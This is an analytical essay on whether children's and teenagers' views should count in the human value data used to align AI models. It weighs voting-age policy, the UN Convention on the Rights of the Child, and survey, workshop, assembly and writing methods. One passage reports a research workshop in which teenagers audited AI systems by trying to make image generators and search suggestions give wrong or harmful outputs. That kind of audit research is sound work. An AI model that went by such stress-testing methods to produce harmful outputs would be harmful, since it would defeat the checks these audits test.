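Smart and colleagues started from four widely cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central subject. Two researchers scored each paper. On the two questions about whose values a paper is about, the pairs agreed 80 and 87 percent of the time. Smart and colleagues also report that 53 percent of the papers treat values as unchanging, but the pairs agreed on that only 51 percent of the time, barely more than chance,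 so the figure is not very reliable.

A paper may deliberately leave open whose values a model should follow, because its method would work with anyone's. In practice, the model then follows the raters' values. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which is in the sample, acknowledges that its procedure aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Since the large published sets of ratings come from adults, adults' views count by default, though few developers have argued for this.

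### Interests and views

An alignment target can protect children's interests, meaning what is good for them, while ignoring their views. For example, a chatbot might refuse to give a 12-year-old advice on extreme dieting and suggest an adult to talk to, under principles that no 12-year-old ever commented on.

Minors' views can be evidence about their interests, since a pupil whose teachers read her messages knows better than they do what that is like. But many views have little to do with the welfare of the person who holds them. A child who thinks it wrong to kill pigs is concerned about the pigs, and a target that looked after her perfectly would still not include that opinion. Some people add that anyone who must live under a rule has a claim to a say in it, even if others learn nothing from her answer.

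### Four positions

The simplest policy is to count only adults. Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton defended it for elections in a 2006 article in *Political Studies*. They argued that the voting age should be based on political maturity and that British survey data showed 16- and 17-year-olds were less politically mature than older people. Another defence, which doesn't depend on how much teenagers know, is that an age limit makes everyone wait the same number of years and so gives people an equal say over their whole lives, whereas denying women the vote shut them out for life.

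The whole-life defence of leaving out minors, that their views will count once they are adults, fails if the value data are frozen. A person born in 2010 can vote in 2028, but an archive that closed in November 2022 will never contain her adult opinions. The defence therefore requires new data from each cohort as it turns 18.

Others would represent children through their parents and protective law. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested that parents vote on their children's behalf, so that everyone would count from birth, represented by the people who usually know them best. A developer could also ask parents what they want for their children. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* describes discussions in which participants wondered whether consulting caregivers or using synthetic data could avoid the risks of involving children in AI testing. Synthetic data would probably mean having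 a model imitate children, and models asked to answer as members of a group tend to exaggerate what is typical of that group.

An archive of pre-2022 web text already meets much of this demand, because parents wrote a great deal of it. Parents can also defend a child who cannot yet speak, but they represent a child poorly when the child disagrees with them.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives every child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child. Governments must give those views due weight "in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The committee that monitors the treaty stated in 2009 that the right has no minimum age, that governments should presume that a child can form a view, and that age alone cannot determine how much weight the view gets. The treaty binds governments rather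 than companies, and the United States has never ratified it.

Graded weight suits the way abilities develop, and it avoids the oddity of an opinion that counts for nothing on Monday and fully on Tuesday. Scottish family law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to form a view. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has proposed giving children fractional votes that grow with age. In a survey, the equivalent is a weighted average,

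$$\bar v=\frac{\sum_i w(a_i)\,v_i}{\sum_i w(a_i)}, \qquad w(a)=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{18}\right)$$

where v is 1 if a person agrees and 0 otherwise, and a is the person's age. Under this invented rule a 9-year-old has half an adult's weight and a 16-year-old about nine-tenths. A judge can spend an hour finding out how well one child understands one question, as Article 12 intends. A developer with a thousand questionnaires sees mostly ages, so any formula of this kind relies on the very shortcut that the committee warns against.

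The last position is to count children equally. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2024), a German think tank, wants young people to be able to vote as soon as they wish to, with no minimum age. It reasons that state power comes from the whole people, and that young people need a say even more as populations age. The political scientist David Runciman has argued for voting from the age of six, partly because adults aren't tested for competence. For value data, letting children join when they like would bring in the keenest first, and probably many with politically keen parents. A random sample of children would avoid that.

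### Votes at 16 in late 2026

Much of the evidence on teenagers' political judgement comes from places that lowered the voting age. Eichhorn and Bergh write in *Lowering the Voting Age to 16 in Practice* that research on the subject used to be rather speculative because few countries had made the change.

Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can now vote in all elections in Austria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Malta and Nicaragua, according to Huebner and Sanhueza Petrarca's *Votes at 16*. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16 2026* (2026) lists places where they can vote in some elections: Belgium and Germany for European elections, and Scotland and Wales for devolved and local elections. Estonia has let them vote in local elections since 2017, and its parliament voted 59 to 28 to add European elections from 2029, according to ERR News' *Estonian parliament supports lower voting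 age at European Parliament elections*. The proposal's sponsors argued that an ageing population gives older voters ever more power.

Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, backs lowering the voting age to 16 as part of a new constitution (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *Hungarian prime minister backs lowering voting age to 16*). In New Zealand, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a voting age of 18 was unjustified age discrimination, and the Labour government promised a bill to lower it. After Labour lost the 2023 election, the National government ruled out the change, according to the Parliament of Australia.

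In the United Kingdom, the Representation of the People Bill would set the voting age at 16 for all elections. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) gives fairness as the main reason, since today's decisions will affect young people all their lives. The House of Lords was examining the bill in committee in late November 2026. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists amendments that would keep the age at 18 for the House of Commons, set it at 17, or require a referendum. *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84* (UK Parliament) calls for an independent review that would consider how well the new voters understand the way their votes are counted.

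The Conservative peer Lord Udny-Lister accuses Labour of "gerrymandering the franchise", Llewelyn reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*. Baroness Coffey, also a Conservative, suspects Labour of seeking an advantage too, but warns the party that in recent polling the teenagers who would gain the vote chose Reform and the Greens at least as often as Labour. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for lowering the voting age, thinks the change is highly unlikely to affect results directly.

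The arithmetic supports the campaigners. Lord Udny-Lister puts the number of new voters at 1.7 million, which is about 3.4 percent of the enlarged electorate if 48 million people are already registered. If their support for a policy differed from everyone else's by 20 points, including them would move the national average by about 0.7 points. Counting 16- and 17-year-olds in data on people's values would also barely change an average over the whole population. Including them would matter if a developer looked at groups separately or gave people more weight on questions that mainly concern them.

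### Three cases

Each policy treats the following opinions differently. A 9-year-old thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. A 16-year-old thinks his school should never read pupils' private messages. A 17-year-old has a political opinion that will probably change within a year.

| Policy | 9, animal farming | 16, school surveillance | 17, changing opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults only | No weight | No weight, though recent leavers count | Counts from her next birthday |
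| Parents and law | Her parents' view counts | His parents' view counts | Her parents' view counts |
| Age and maturity | Some weight, if farming is a matter affecting her | Nearly full weight | Nearly full weight |
| Equal | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight, until somebody asks again |

Children seem to differ from adults in how they view animals. In a study published in 2022, the psychologist Luke McGuire and his collaborators questioned 479 people in England. Those aged 9 to 11 drew less of a moral line between humans and animals than adults did, and found eating animals less acceptable. Counting opinions can't show whether this is because adults have learned something about food and farming that children don't know, or because they have got used to eating meat and stopped asking whether they should.

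If people generally hold this view as children and lose it later, it is an age effect. Normally a developer could find such a view in the writing of earlier young people, but very few nine-year-olds publish anything, so archives from every period lack it. The 2022 cutoff didn't cause this gap and newer web text won't fill it, so a developer who wants children's opinions about animals has to ask children.

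A 16-year-old has experience of school surveillance that most adults lack, because many left school before software could scan every pupil's messages. His parents may not represent him well, since they may have asked for the scanning. An 18-year-old who left school last summer is a much better substitute, so the adults-only policy is less harmful here than it first appears. Tea Danilov, who heads a foresight centre at the Estonian parliament, argues in Estonian World's *A mental health crisis is holding back young Estonians’ participation in society* for giving pupils more say over school matters such as the start of the day and the canteen menu.

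Giving a minor's view the same weight as an adult's might be too little on questions that mainly affect minors. If a survey of the whole population asks about school surveillance, the pupils under surveillance are far outnumbered by other respondents, such as pensioners. One remedy, suggested by the phrase "matters affecting the child" in Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, is to report pupils' answers to such questions separately and give them more weight than their share of the population.

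Whether a 17-year-old's changing opinions are a problem depends on how often the developer repeats the survey. If the developer surveys a new sample every year, her opinion counts while she holds it, and another 17-year-old answers the next year. The average stays accurate even as individuals change their minds. If the developer surveys once and uses the answers for a decade, her opinion at 17 will still represent her at 27. Leaving her out for a year would help very little, because at 18 she may be about to change her mind again.

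### Incompetence, instability and manipulation

Minors' competence depends on their age and the task. A team of psychologists tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and reported in 2019 that reasoning ability reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint and resistance to pressure kept developing past 18. Answering a questionnaire at one's own pace mostly requires reasoning.

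Voting studies disagree, which may be because some surveyed teenagers before they could vote and others afterward. Chan and Clayton's British teenagers had no vote and little reason to follow politics. Researchers who surveyed Austrians before the 2009 European election, two years after Austria lowered the voting age, found that under-18s were less likely to vote than older people but chose parties that matched their views about as well. Kilp, in *The youth on the competence of the youth in elections*, also concludes that 16- and 17-year-olds have the minimal skills and knowledge they need, but his evidence is weaker because it comes from 29 Estonian students who took a ten-week online civics course.

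Democracies don't test adults' competence before letting them vote, so a developer that excludes a 16-year-old as incompetent should explain why it includes every adult. This argument doesn't extend to a 9-year-old, who may misunderstand the question. But including her by mistake does less harm in a dataset of people's values than in an election, because a developer can compare her answer with older people's and ask her why she gave it.

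The objection that minors' views are unstable largely applies to young adults too. The American panel data showed people still making lasting changes to their general political views up to about age 30, and the party preferences of voters under 30 have swung widely from poll to poll. A rule strict enough to exclude 17-year-olds for instability would also exclude most 22-year-olds, who are the only people on the younger side of the cutoff that developers currently hear from.

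The worry about manipulation is better founded. EACEA's *Youth participation in representative democracy* describes a study which found that parents and teachers had the strongest influence on young Estonians' political awareness and that friends had surprisingly little. In ERR News' *Sixteen-year-olds among most active and independent voters*, Anu Toots, a professor of social policy at Tallinn University, argues instead that young people decide more independently because they have few financial links to the state. Both could be right, since a teenager may depend on her parents but not on the government. Employers and spouses influence adults too, but few adults live with someone who can read their answers and take away their phone. Private answers therefore matter more for minors, and school is a bad place to ask them whether schools read too much of what they write.

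Chatbots are the newer influence. Politis' *20 Million Children Using AI, Adopting It Faster Than Adults, UNICEF Says* reports a UNICEF analysis which found that at least 20 million children in 10 countries had used AI, and that more than 2 million, about one in ten, had asked it for advice on things that concerned them. The argument for freezing value data fits these children most naturally, but it also applies to every adult who asks AI for such advice.

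The Lords' argument about gerrymandering also applies here. Whoever chooses the age groups in a sample can choose the ones most likely to approve of the product, and a company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers would have a motive to lower the minimum age, so someone outside the company should draw the sample.

### Asking instead of scraping

Asking minors directly usually requires a parent's consent and the young person's own agreement, which researchers call assent. In the United States, a company that collects identifiable answers online from a child under 13 must also follow COPPA's consent rules. The costs below are rough estimates because studies seldom publish theirs.

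| Method | Cost | Consent | Risk of AI-written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey through parents | Tens of thousands of dollars for 1,000 teenagers | Parent and teenager | Low for multiple choice, higher for open questions |
| Youth panel or workshop | Little pay, a lot of staff time | Parent and teenager | Very low in person |
| Youth assembly | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for a national one | Parent and child, often with travel | Low in the room |
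| Commissioned writing | Low per text, plus transcription | Parent and child, often through a school | High at home, very low by hand in class |
| Dated collection, repeated | The cost of one round, every few years | Again in each round, and at 18 | That of the method it repeats |
| Waiting until 18 | Nothing extra | The adult's own | That of any adult survey |

#### Surveys

Pew Research Center's autumn 2024 survey of American teenagers is a good example of how to survey minors. The polling firm Ipsos already had a panel of adults, recruited mostly by drawing home addresses at random. It asked parents on the panel for permission and then surveyed 1,391 of their children aged 13 to 17. The results describe American teenagers fairly well because Ipsos chose households mostly at random instead of relying on volunteers.

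A larger survey can be less informative. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* draws on a survey of nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries, all of whom had chosen to join a messaging service called U-Report. That averages fewer than 300 respondents per country, and "young people" includes adults. The survey is good evidence of what concerns come up around the world, but it can't show what share of Brazilian 14-year-olds, for example, hold a particular view.

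Requiring parental consent also skews the sample, most strongly on questions where parents and children are most likely to disagree. Parents who read their son's messages, for example, may not let him answer questions about monitoring. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking permission for a general survey, truthfully summarizing its topics, and promising that parents won't see the answers.

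#### Panels and workshops

In a workshop, young people can explain themselves and raise things that no adult thought to ask about. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, had 17 teenagers, aged 13 to 17, audit AI systems by giving them many inputs and examining the outputs for faults. Each teenager joined one of two groups for two hours, with their own and a parent's consent, and earned $10 an hour. Pay for all the participants came to about $340, far less than the researchers' time must have cost.

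The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar by getting them to produce something that was wrong, that was harmful or that they disagreed with. Then they had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, tried again, and used a tool that showed the images from two prompts side by side and helped them write a report. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken the system. They saw harm in the cases described in 19 of the 20 reports and found the reasoning convincing in 18.

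Some contributions depended on the participants' age, such as testing the image generator with "brain rot", a phrase one girl said only people her age used. Others were about values. One boy compared a "genius person" with a "dumb person" and concluded that the generator should refuse to make a picture of a dumb person, an idea nobody had suggested to him. When the researchers asked who should handle such reports, most participants thought of the companies that built the systems, though one expected them to do nothing because "they just want money".

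The same study shows how easily adults can steer the result. The share of prompts about identity, such as race or gender, rose from 11 percent before the lesson to 48 percent afterwards, while the share about controversial topics, such as elections, fell by half. Solyst and colleagues take the rise as a sign of learning, which is reasonable for an educational workshop, but a developer collecting values would have to worry that the answers reflected the lesson rather than the teenagers' own views. Judging reports by whether the researchers agree with them has a similar flaw, because a teenager with a different moral view would look mistaken. The participants were also far from typical. Fifteen were girls, and most already had some experience of computing, because the team recruited through after-school science and technology programmes.

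UNICEF's consultations cover a wider range of young people in less depth. For *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, Özkul and Vosloo (2025) talked with children aged 10 to 17 in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States about what is good for them online. AI came up in all seven countries although the researchers hadn't made it a focus, which is better evidence of concern than answers to a direct question would be. *Me & AI*, from the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, reports on a consultation of more than 1,100 children from 49 countries, which the charity and its partners held ahead of a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The priorities it reports, that AI should be safe, transparent and respectful of rights, are close to what 5Rights campaigns for. Publishing the questions and the raw answers would let outsiders see how much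 of the wording was the children's own.

#### Assemblies

An assembly gives its members time and expert advice before asking what they think. In 2022, Ireland held one on biodiversity loss with 35 members aged 7 to 17, who produced 58 calls to action. A 9-year-old with opinions about farm animals could have taken part, and would have learned how farms work before voting. The nearest guide to cost is an assembly of adults, Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 for about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member.

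Thirty-five people can't show how common an opinion is, and what they say after two weekends of discussion differs from what their classmates would say. That difference is an advantage if a developer wants children's considered judgement. An assembly also makes it easy to see who spoke to the members and what they heard, whereas nobody can reconstruct the influences on a forum post.

#### Commissioned writing

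Developers of language models can train directly on written answers, which is an advantage over ticked boxes. In 1969, researchers following people born in Great Britain in a single week of March 1958 asked them, at 11, to imagine they were 25 and write about the life they were leading. More than 13,000 did so, by hand and in about half an hour. Researchers have kept questioning the same people since, so they can compare what a child expected with what the adult did and thought.

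Repeating this with a moral question, such as whether a chatbot should tell parents what a child confides in it, would produce argued writing, which is the hardest kind to trust when it comes from school websites. Pupils would write on paper in a room without devices, for no marks, and the organisers would not assign a side. A supervised half-hour rules out chatbot-written text, but not opinions that pupils got from a chatbot earlier. An online essay competition with a prize would be cheaper but would attract AI-written entries.

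#### Dated collections

Asking new samples the same questions at regular intervals tracks both changing opinions and new cohorts. Following the same people as well shows who changed. The government-funded study Growing Up in Ireland began with about 11,000 infants born in late 2007 and early 2008, and its later rounds included one when they were 13. They were 14 at the cutoff, so their answers at 13 date from before ChatGPT, and a developer could compare them with the same people's answers as adults. The study mostly covers health, family and school and has little on moral and political opinion, but its design would suit those subjects.

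Each round should record the date, the exact wording and how much the person uses chatbots, and should keep the old questions while adding new ones. At 18, every contributor should get to decide whether their answers stay in the collection, since a parent made the original decision. The British voting bill offers a precedent for protecting privacy. It would let people register from 14, but the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government says that nobody under 16 would appear on any public version of the register. A collection could likewise store names separately, under strict access, and publish only the answers.

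#### Waiting until 18

Waiting until minors turn 18 to ask for their views requires no parental consent, and adults have already been consulted on how AI should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the results. Repeating the exercise in 2028 would include the first adults who were under 13 at the cutoff, and would cost no more than the original.

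Waiting until minors turn 18 does little harm for some questions, such as those about school, which new adults remember well. Other questions, such as what a 13-year-old wants a chatbot to do with a secret, need an answer from someone who is still a child. People who are 13 in 2026 will turn 18 in 2031, after five more years of talking with chatbots. If nobody asks them now, developers will then have to rely on their memories of what they thought as children, and surveys that ask adults what they used to think get unreliable answers.
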